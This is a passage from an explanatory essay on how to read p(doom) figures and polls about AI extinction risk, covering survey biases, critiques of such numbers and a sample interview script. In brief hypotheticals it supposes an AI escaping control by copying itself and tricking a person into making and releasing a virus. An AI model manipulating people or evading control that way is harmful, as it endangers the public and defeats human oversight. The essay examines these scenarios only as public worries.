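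The polls' results are closer together if you count only the strongest answers. In September, 37% of Politico's sample saw a significant risk or were almost certain, and 38% of Quinnipiac's were very concerned. In October, 33% of the ABC sample saw a high risk of extinction. Before the autumn's news, 27% of The Argument's voters thought extinction likely. These people answered different questions, so the similarity may be partly luck. But "about a third of Americans are seriously worried" is a safer summary of autumn 2026 than 63% or 73%, because those totals include many people who chose an answer from the middle of the scale.

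### Deadlines, conditions and lists

The questions in the first table, as reported, gave no date, so a pollster counts someone who expects extinction in 2500 together with someone who expects it before 2030.

From an online poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The figures are too old to describe opinion today, but they show that people can think extinction is that likely within 50 years without thinking so for the next 10. AI researchers hardly changed their answers when AI Impacts added a deadline of 100 years, perhaps because that deadline, unlike one of 10 years, was too distant to rule much out.

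Adding a condition to a question can change what the answers mean as much as adding a date. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans consider significant harm to humanity very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards". As with the Harvard question, people who don't expect companies to do that could agree without being worried.

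People seem much less worried about AI when they have to compare it with other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 adults a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three of the most likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Two months later, 53% of another YouGov sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity.

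These results can both be right. A person who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than war, climate change and disease, would leave it off the list. The list also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, because someone who thinks it very unlikely can still name nuclear war as the most likely cause. The share who choose AI also depends on how many causes people can pick. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 for the single most likely cause, it estimated that only 4% of adults would choose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

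Asking people to choose from a list may change which party looks more worried. In YouGov's poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. In the ABC poll 14 months later, where people rated the risk of extinction from AI separately, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called it high. One possible explanation is that 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices in the YouGov poll on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. But people who gave YouGov an answer chose only 2.3 causes on average, so many could have chosen another. The gap in YouGov's 2025 poll was also small enough that it may be partly due to chance, and between the two polls President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured Republicans.

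### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call *agreement bias* or acquiescence. This matters here because many pollsters present a frightening statement without an opposing one.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll asked people how likely several statements were. Between 53% and 64% called each of the five that Android Central quotes somewhat or very likely. That includes 61% for "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" and 63% for AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both likely, though the two seem to conflict.

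A simple model shows what this could do to the headline figure. Suppose a share *a* of people call any statement likely, and a share *t* of everyone else sincerely thinks a particular statement is likely. The pollster will then report

share calling it likely = *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*

For the exact opposite of that statement, the sincere share is 1 − *t*, so the pollster will report *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*). The two results add up to 1 + *a*, so the excess over 100% is the share of people who agree with anything. If YouGov's two statements were exact opposites, that share would be 24%. Of the 53% who agreed that AI would probably destroy humanity, 24 points would be people who agree with anything and 29 points would be people who meant it.

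Agreement bias is only one possible explanation of the 24%, and its real effect could be much smaller. Someone can believe both statements, because an AI no cleverer than a person might escape control by making a million copies of itself. People could also call two rival outcomes "somewhat likely" if each had an even chance. To measure agreement bias, a pollster would have to give half the sample the opposite statement, such as "Humanity will survive the development of AI".

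Agree-or-disagree questions carry the same danger. In 2023, GDN Online reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Yes-or-no questions can have the same problem. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave making weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Sixty-three per cent said yes and 17% said no. Tversky and Koehler's work on judgement suggests that the examples probably made people more likely to say yes. Even without them, it is hard to deny that someone could use AI dangerously.

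### Careless answers and missing ones

Online panels often pay people in points or small sums, which gives them a reason to hurry. Pollsters try to catch careless respondents with *attention checks*, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, factored in whether people had passed such checks when it weighted its sample of 1,007 likely voters (AIPI, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

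YouGov's list of extinction threats allows a rough check on how many people answered at random. Three per cent chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes, including 6% of people under 30 and 0% of those 65 and over. Another option, an alien invasion, was chosen by 2%. Some of these people were joking, and a few may be sincere. But if everyone who chose aliens was clicking at random, people clicking at random would have chosen AI about as often. That would account for roughly 2 of the 16 percentage points for AI, leaving 14.

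Random clicking is a bigger problem for rare opinions than for common ones. If a tenth of a sample clicks at random on a scale of five answers, an answer that 1% of the attentive people choose will get nearly 3% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), while one that 37% of them choose will get about 35%. Careless people who always choose the first answer, or who agree with everything, could distort the large percentages more than random clickers do, because their errors all go the same way.

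Without a "don't know" option, people who have no opinion have to make one up or skip the question. Demand Progress offered "unsure", and 20% chose it. In the Politico poll, 22% didn't know whether companies should pause the development of more advanced AI. In YouGov's poll, 40% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all", but only 10% answered "don't know" when asked for the most likely causes of extinction. Some of that difference is reasonable, because people can have an opinion about nuclear war without understanding AI. But it also suggests that many people who tell a pollster how dangerous AI is are giving a first impression.

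### Why so few people rank AI as a top issue

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So most of the voters who listed AI did not think extinction likely, and were presumably concerned about jobs or data centres. Expecting extinction made little difference to how people ranked AI. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73), and rounding alone could account for the gap.

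One explanation is that people don't mean their answers literally. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the answers to the Politico poll as a sign of how deeply Americans dislike and fear AI, and warns against using majority opinion as a guide to the actual risk. Someone angry about AI may call extinction likely to complain about it, much as people say a politician will be the death of the country. A voter who truly expected AI to kill everyone would be unlikely to put two other issues first.

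A voter who expects AI to kill everyone may still rank other issues higher, especially if they expect it to happen in a hundred years or see no way of preventing it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity. But he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he said of where the technology was heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People choose their top issues partly by what affects them now and what they think a politician could change. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll, similarly think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. On this view, the "don't care" in their headline is too harsh.

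In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults directly how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important. This is weak evidence that people feel strongly about it, because it is easy to call something important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and the economy.

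Questions that mention a trade-off are more revealing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The public was divided when Public First asked about a harder trade-off. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to stay ahead.

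Public First also found that 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, at least 15% of all adults saw that risk and didn't choose a pause. They may not have taken their own answer very seriously, or they may have wanted something between pausing and continuing. When Quinnipiac offered more choices, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

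The trade-offs suggest that the public's answers are more than complaints about AI, although they don't show that people who answered "likely" had made a considered forecast. They also suggest that a low ranking in June 2026 was a poor guide to what voters would do later. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected the right to abortion, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make voters treat AI the same way.

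## What a listener can conclude from someone's number

A poll combines thousands of answers, but in an interview or at a party a listener usually hears one person's percentage and has to interpret it. Some people who are very worried about AI think a listener can learn so little from it that others should stop asking. They object partly to the number itself, however sensibly people use it, and partly to how people use it, which could change.

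### Yudkowsky's five complaints

Yudkowsky says he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI. Just as they seemed to be listening, he says, they started exchanging p(doom) figures instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread in which he lists five complaints about p(doom).

His first is that a probability of doom should assume a particular course of action. People can deal with this by giving conditional probabilities.

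He also complains that people who give the same number may have completely different ideas of how events will go. Suppose Rosa and Karl both say 5.7%. Rosa sees a 5% chance that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and certainly kill everyone, a 70% chance that AI will develop slowly with a 1% risk, and a 25% chance that AI is mostly hype and poses no risk. That gives 5% + 0.7% + 0% = 5.7%. Karl is sure that AI will develop slowly, and puts the risk at 5.7%. If both learn that a sudden arrival is impossible, Rosa's estimate falls to about 0.7%, while Karl's stays at 5.7%.

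One reader of the thread compared this to two people who each have a list of numbers and tell each other only the average. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, though one list might be 1 and 13 and the other 6, 7 and 8. Before they spoke, they were aware that they knew nothing about each other's lists. Another reader accepted that this happens but thought the solution was to teach people about the mistake and have them describe scenarios along with their numbers. That would help, but by proposing it the reader concedes that the number isn't enough by itself.

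The third complaint, from Yudkowsky, is that people's intuitions here are "pretty rough log-odds", and that forcing them into numbers may do violence to one's own mind. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are 1 to 9 for a probability of 10%, so each doubling of the odds is an equal step. If someone's intuition is only accurate to within three doublings either way, their answer of 10% could mean anything from 1.4% (odds of 1 to 72) to 47% (8 to 9).

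A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself, in an essay that described humanity's chance of success in log-odds. He replied that the essay was about fighting to change the odds and never tried to give an absolute number. People still assign him one, such as the figure of more than 95% in a table in Shendruk's article.

Other readers thought numbers had obvious advantages, such as clarity and the chance to check several of them against each other, and asked why these didn't outweigh the harm. One reader replied that working out a number can clarify your thinking, but other people need to hear the thinking itself. This reader leaves numbers out of posts because otherwise half of the comments are about the number.

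Yudkowsky's fourth complaint is that most people lack the calibration training they would need to give a meaningful answer. This is a good reason to distrust a passer-by's percentage, but a weaker one for refusing to ask experienced forecasters. His last complaint is that the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which identifies you to others and makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. This complaint is only about how people use p(doom), whereas a number would hide Rosa's and Karl's reasons even in a polite exchange.

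Neel Nanda raised both kinds of objection when he refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He objected to the number because he wasn't confident in his answer, and to the custom of asking for one because he thinks off-the-cuff figures are given false importance.

People who lack confidence in a single number can show it by giving a wide range. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, If Anyone Builds It's page of quotations for readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Jan Leike agreeing to "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. But everyone who answers, even with a wide range, helps to keep up the custom of asking for a number. If everyone with Nanda's doubts declined, though, reporters would hear numbers only from people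 who are sure of themselves.

### What the estimates rest on

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince someone who doubts their probability, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, which statisticians call a *reference class*. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and picking a slightly different group might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Nobody can learn from these whether people can build superintelligence or will lose control of it.

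A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often a huge one should happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on future technology and on governments, and there is no such theory for either.

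That leaves the forecaster's track record. Someone who has often been right may not need to explain a forecast, but skill at predicting one kind of event may have nothing to do with skill at predicting another. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is at least as far from anything forecasters have practised on as an alien landing is from an election.

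Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the events they forecast have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the exaggeration affects only one event in a hundred and worsens the score very little each time. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the exact forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

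These figures are so high partly because the two people are assumed to forecast different events, so their luck is separate. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough under the first rule. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Researchers could ask that many questions, and Karger's tests with lightning and falling fridges are a start. But the problem of the election forecaster remains, because someone who is good at estimating deaths from lightning may still be bad at estimating deaths from AI.

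Pressing someone for a number when they have nothing to base it on can also produce a surprisingly high one. One critic of p(doom) imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that somebody will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea, but when the journalist insists, he says the probability could be anything from one in 10¹⁰⁰ up to 1, and gives each tenfold step an equal 1% chance. The middle of his range is one in 10⁵⁰, which is practically zero, but the average is about 0.43%, almost all of it from the step between 1 in 10 and 1. The newspaper then reports that a renowned cosmologist sees a 1 in 230 chance of the universe shutting down.

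A reader replied that the cosmologist had chosen a bad way to express ignorance, and that seems right. If he had started his range at one in ten billion, the average would have been 4.3%, ten times higher, even though he knew no more about simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that p(doom) depends on arbitrary choices like this one, which listeners never see.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

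In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, compared such forecasts to religious arguments. She said scientific claims have to be *falsifiable*, meaning that some observation could show them to be false. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, said laws need to rest on a chain of physical evidence. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, and called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving".

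Soares, whom CNN also interviewed, thinks the exact method doesn't matter, because an AI that could improve itself would find methods people can't imagine. This may be true, but a sceptic has no way to check it.

How far Khlaaf's objection applies depends on the size of the number. Suppose AI has not killed everyone by 2036. Someone who had put the chance of extinction by then at 95% gave survival only a 5% chance, while someone who had said 10% gave it 90%. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by 18 to 1, which is strong evidence. But it would favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1 (99.9/90). So ten years of survival could discredit the most pessimistic forecasts that name a date, but it would barely count against Hubinger's if he meant a figure close to 10%.

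A sceptic who says the risk is negligible has the same difficulty, because only human extinction could prove the sceptic wrong, and nobody would be left to notice. Both sides can do better by making smaller claims that people can test. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a cleverer AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Researchers can test how much today's models help someone in a laboratory. Khlaaf points out that nuclear weapons facilities have no connection to the public internet, which inspectors can verify. Such results would give people reasons to change their estimates, though they wouldn't show which estimate of extinction was correct.

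### Deciding without a number

Many defenders of p(doom) are *Bayesians*, who think a rational person represents uncertainty with credences and revises them as evidence comes in. On this view, you can have a credence in something that has never happened. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of this theory. He and Narayanan say they accept, in principle, giving unique events a probability. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments relying on them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one.

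A better reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and that their decisions depend on some view of the risk. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost a million lives by delaying new medicines, and would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. With 8.3 billion people alive, and *p* as the probability of extinction without the pause, the average number of lives it saves is

0.1 × *p* × 8.3 billion

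This is more than a million if *p* is above about 0.12%. A minister who accepts these assumptions but rejects the pause because it would cause too many deaths is treating the risk as smaller than that. A minister who does so without naming a figure is still making this judgement, but it is harder for anyone else to question.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They say Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit for the label at around 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. He also asked whether the policies they want, which should help even if the risk is negligible, shouldn't also help if it is high.

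Part of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but set aside reasons why they might underestimate it, because they think those who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their numbers. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else would ask the companies to justify theirs. Better forecasting wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about politics.

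The Bayesian reply shows that people can't avoid estimating, but not that any particular estimate deserves trust. The 0.12% in the example is only the probability at which the decision changes. For people who consider extinction infinitely bad, because it prevents all future lives, any probability above zero justifies any measure that reduces it, so the size of the number doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs everything else.

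Numbers are also useful for following how opinion changes. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. On February 9, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a good example of forecasting an event with few close precedents, although a defender of forecasting picked it. News of troop movements was also arriving every day, while evidence about extinction arrives much more slowly.

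### Counting the same opinion twice

A listener who doesn't trust any one person's estimate may average several. This works best when people's mistakes are independent, so that high and low guesses cancel out. But people who work on AI know each other's numbers, and sensible people take others' views into account, so their mistakes may not be independent.

Suppose three researchers privately put the risk at 50%, 10% and 10%. They compare notes, and each moves halfway towards the group's mean.

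| | Private view | After comparing |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 50% | 36.7% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 16.7% |
| Third researcher | 10% | 16.7% |
| Mean | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 40 points | 20 points |

Suppose three experts put the risk at 50%, 10% and 10%, and each then moves their answer halfway to the group's average. The average stays the same, but the differences between their answers halve, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. If they do this five times, their answers will be 24.2%, 22.9% and 22.9%. A reporter who heard those answers would write that experts agree on about 23%, when one of them originally thought the risk was five times as high as the others did.

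If the researchers speak one after another, the mean changes too. Suppose each gives an answer halfway between their private view and the average of the answers so far. If the most worried researcher speaks first, the three answers are 50%, 30% and 25%, with a mean of 35%. If that researcher speaks last, the answers are 10%, 10% and 30%, with a mean of 16.7%. The earlier speakers' opinions count more because the later answers partly repeat them.

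Answers in forecasting tournaments could also move closer together without any new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people for predicting what others would say about 2100. It has since published the medians, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants may start from those and adjust them slightly.

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with the AI testing organisation METR, Geoffrey Hinton said that his well-known figure of 10% to 20% took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. He actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. If a listener takes 15% as Hinton's view and averages it with 0% from an optimist, the result is 7.5%. Using 50% for his private view would give 25%. The first average counts the optimists' views twice, because Hinton had already lowered his public figure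 to allow for them.

Axios gave Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while If Anyone Builds It quotes only "more than 50 percent". Both are fair reports of something he said. The lower range is what he thinks after taking other people's opinions into account, so it is the better guide to what he would plan for. The higher figure is his view before that adjustment, so it is more useful to someone who wants to combine his opinion with other people's.

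Neither is a measurement. In a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Hinton placed himself somewhere between his friend Yann LeCun, who expects people to stay in control, and Yudkowsky, who expects AI to wipe everyone out. He called his 10% to 20% "just gut", based on the hope that enough clever people will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm us. A month later, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he accepted a figure of about 20% within 20 years. He and his interviewer also had to clear up whether this meant a 20% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 20% of people do. (It was the chance that everyone dies.)

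Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* interprets Hinton's range as an admission that he has no more idea than anyone else. That slightly overstates his uncertainty, because he calls both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions extreme. A listener can conclude that Hinton thinks the danger is real and the outcome uncertain, but not that he has grounds for preferring 15% to 30%.

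One proposed remedy is to ask people what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's views. The critic who suggests this says his own answer would be 100%, because he fails whenever he tries to tell a detailed story in which superintelligence turns out well. He doesn't believe the 100%, and his considered estimate is much lower. A participant in the institute's 2022 tournament objected that people adjust their first impressions by looking at history as well as by copying others. For example, they look at what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals, or how the first governments with standing armies avoided coups. A considered estimate may therefore contain both borrowed opinions and independent evidence, and a listener can't separate them.

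Asking what changed someone's mind can be more useful than asking for their number. Suppose a pessimist who was 99% sure of extinction hears about a promising safety technique and is now 90% sure. Their odds of extinction have dropped from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. A listener who thinks the risk is 10%, and hears only "90%", may become more worried. But if the listener finds the technique as convincing as the pessimist does, their own odds should also fall by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99, which lowers their estimate to 1%.

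### The number as a badge

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards, and says that even 5% should cause extreme alarm. One reader of Yudkowsky's thread dislikes how quickly people with high and low numbers dismiss each other. If who listens to you depends on your number, you have a reason to choose one that gets you the audience you want.

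These complaints about how people use p(doom) are plausible, but they rest on what the critics have noticed among people they know, and they don't show how many people skew their answers. People also signal loyalty without numbers, by calling themselves "doomers" or "accelerationists".

Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, defends the question because his guests respond to it so differently. If nearly everyone answered between 10% and 90%, he says, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either get stuck on whether such probabilities make sense or give an answer he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. He admits that asking may yield only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, but he thinks it is the most important bit to get first.

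Shapira's example is a debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball. Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants to ban the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is a consensus that it will be safe. Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes a ban. Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this difference largely explains their policies. It probably explains a good deal, since few people would want to ban something they thought almost harmless. But we can't tell from one debate whether the estimate or the view on a ban came first, and someone who dislikes bans for other reasons may be more willing to believe the risk is low.

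Shapira also treats the number as a test of whether a guest is being reasonable. A critic replied that whether a belief is reasonable depends on how the person arrived at it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* has the same weakness. Its author, whose own figure is about 80%, asks employees of AI companies for their figures to decide what to talk about with them. If someone says 80%, the author doesn't need to persuade them and can discuss what to do. The author assumes that someone who says less than 1% probably hasn't heard the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project are good evidence against that assumption, because they knew the worried side's arguments well and still put the risk near 0.1%.

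The essay makes a better point when it describes the number as a way to start a conversation. "How likely?" leads naturally to "Why?", and the author wants to hear the reasons. The author thinks the number is hardly worth discussing between two people who already know the subject.

Asking for a number can also reveal alarm that people are too polite to express. One participant in the debate describes talking to cheerful AI safety researchers who never mention the danger and assuming they are optimists, when some of them think everyone will probably die. They may have said so a dozen times before and not want to sound like propagandists. If you ask them how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. If you ask for their p(doom), they usually give a figure, even if they complain about the question first.

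Numbers can also expose mistakes, including mistakes by people who defend using numbers. One defender imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to today's risk (0.01 × 0.001), ten times the sceptic's total, so at least one of the three figures has to change. Nobody could have spotted the problem if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible", the attack "unlikely" and the new risk "worrying".

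## Writing the questionnaire or the interview

Before writing a question about extinction, an interviewer has to decide what they want to learn. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% of the 3,718 answers named an existential risk. That December, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similar, and 51% gave a probability of 10% or more.

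The same researcher could easily have given both answers, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. Their result is good evidence of what researchers worry about, but it can't show how likely they think extinction is. The team separately counted worries about keeping AI under control (4%), and some of the researchers who gave that answer may have been thinking of extinction.

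| What the interviewer wants to learn | A suitable question | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What the person expects | "Do you expect AI to kill everyone by 2050?" | How much risk they see, since "probably not" fits both 1% and 30% |
| How much risk they see | "How likely is it, if you can say?" | Why they think so |
| Their reasons | "What would have to happen for you to be wrong?" | How common those reasons are among other people |

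### A short interview

The script below covers all three and takes perhaps ten minutes. Evidence supports several of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole script, so the choice of questions is partly a judgement. The answers come from an imaginary respondent, Helen, who runs a hospital's computer systems. A week earlier, a colleague asked for her p(doom) over lunch, and she said "Oh, 30%".

| Question | Helen's answer |
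|---|---|
| What do you expect AI to do to people's lives between now and 2050? | "A lot of office jobs will go. Medicine will get better. I worry about what my kids will do for work." |
| Do you expect AI to kill everyone by 2050? You can say yes, probably, probably not, no, or don't know. | "Probably not." |
| What would have to happen for you to be wrong? | "The companies would have to keep racing until AI runs itself, and nobody would stop them even after a terrible accident." |
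| Suppose governments let the companies carry on as they do now. Would you expect AI to kill everyone by 2050? | "Then I don't know." |
| Suppose governments make them wait for outside inspectors before building each more powerful model. Would you expect it then? | "No." |
| Which of those two is more likely? | "The inspectors. I'd say four to one. There'll be a scare, and people will demand it." |
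| Some people can put a range on the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, taking everything into account, and others can't. Do you have one? | "Somewhere from 3% to 10%." |

The interviewer then asks about the 30%. Helen says she meant the chance of everyone dying if the companies carry on as they are. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they will, so this case contributes 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, to her overall probability. She sees almost no risk if inspectors step in, so her range of 3% to 10% fits her other answers.

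A reporter who had heard only the 30% would have written that the head of a hospital's computer systems sees a 30% chance of AI killing everyone, which is about five times her actual estimate. Readers would also have assumed that she expects nothing to be done, when she expects governments to act. "Probably not" would have been more accurate but would have hidden how much her confidence depends on governments. A fair report needs two sentences: "Helen expects humanity to survive, because she thinks an accident will force governments to slow AI down. She puts the risk of extinction by 2050 at 3% to 10%, and isn't sure what would happen if companies carried on as they are."

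If Helen had declined to give a range, the interviewer would still have had six useful answers. An interviewer with more time could add Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction.

The third question, which asks someone who answered "probably not" how they could be wrong, makes them think of ways for everyone to die. Tversky and Koehler's work suggests that this will raise the range they give later. The interviewer can partly make up for it by also asking why the person thinks people will survive. Including the third question is a judgement that the reasons are worth some distortion of the number, and someone who mainly wants the number would do better to leave it out.

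### Question order and anchoring

The script starts with an open question, which people answer in their own words, because any list of answers changes what they mention. After the 2008 American election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when it was one of five answers on offer, but only 35% named it without a list. Of this second group, 43% gave an answer that wasn't one of the five. More researchers in the London survey might similarly have named extinction as their main worry if they had picked from a list that included it.

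An open question also has to come early to be useful, since people tend to mention whatever came up in earlier questions. If Helen had first heard a question about extinction, the interviewer couldn't have known whether she would have thought of it herself.

Earlier questions affect the answers to multiple-choice questions too. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among people who had just been asked whether they approved of President Bush.

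The direction of such an effect is hard to predict. In one experiment, 37% favoured legal agreements giving same-sex couples the rights of married couples, but 45% did when a question about same-sex marriage came first, presumably because the agreements then looked like a compromise. In another, people's answers to two questions moved closer together. After being asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republican ones, 81% wanted Republicans to work with Obama, compared with 66% otherwise. So a question about nuclear war just before one about AI might make AI seem mild by comparison, or it might make people think of disasters.

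When a specific question comes before a general one, people often leave the specific matter out of their general answer to avoid repeating themselves. If a pollster asks about extinction and then about the dangers of AI overall, answers to the second question may therefore leave out extinction. Asking the general question first avoids this. When questions have no natural order, pollsters can shuffle them for each person. Pew Research Center points out that this spreads the effects of question order evenly across the questions but doesn't remove them.

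The Journalist's Resource advises reporters to check whether the order of a poll's questions could have affected the answers before they write about it. In its example, Americans were less likely to support affirmative action for women if they were first asked about affirmative action for racial minorities.

*Anchoring*, a related problem, shifts people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. An interviewer who says "Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10%. What about you?" will learn less about the person's own view. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of rare events probably had a similar effect. The script therefore mentions no probabilities before Helen gives her own.

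Asking for the range last may skew Helen's answer, because by then she has spent several minutes thinking about how AI might kill everyone. But asking for it first would have made her defend it for the rest of the conversation. That is a judgement about how people behave in interviews, and a pollster could test it by asking half of a sample for the range first.

### Choosing the answers people can give

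A *balanced* scale offers as many answers on one side as on the other. "Certain, very likely, likely, fairly likely, unlikely" is unbalanced, because four of its five answers are on the likely side. Helen's second question has two answers on each side and a "don't know". Pew Research Center recommends no more than four or five answers, especially in telephone surveys, because people struggle to keep more in mind.

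People surveyed by telephone tend to pick answers near the end of the list, while people filling in a form tend to pick those near the top. Shuffling a scale that runs from "yes" to "no" would confuse respondents, but pollsters can reverse it for half of the sample.

A balanced scale can still suit the subject badly. Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience seven ranges arranged evenly around "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". The lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", so a person who thinks the risk is 4% had to tick the same box as one who thinks it is one in a billion. This did little harm at Harvard, where most people chose much higher ranges. But the median AI researcher in 2023 answered 5%, so the same scale would have put a large share of researchers in the bottom box. A questionnaire for researchers needs several options below 5%, even though offering them may encourage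 low answers.

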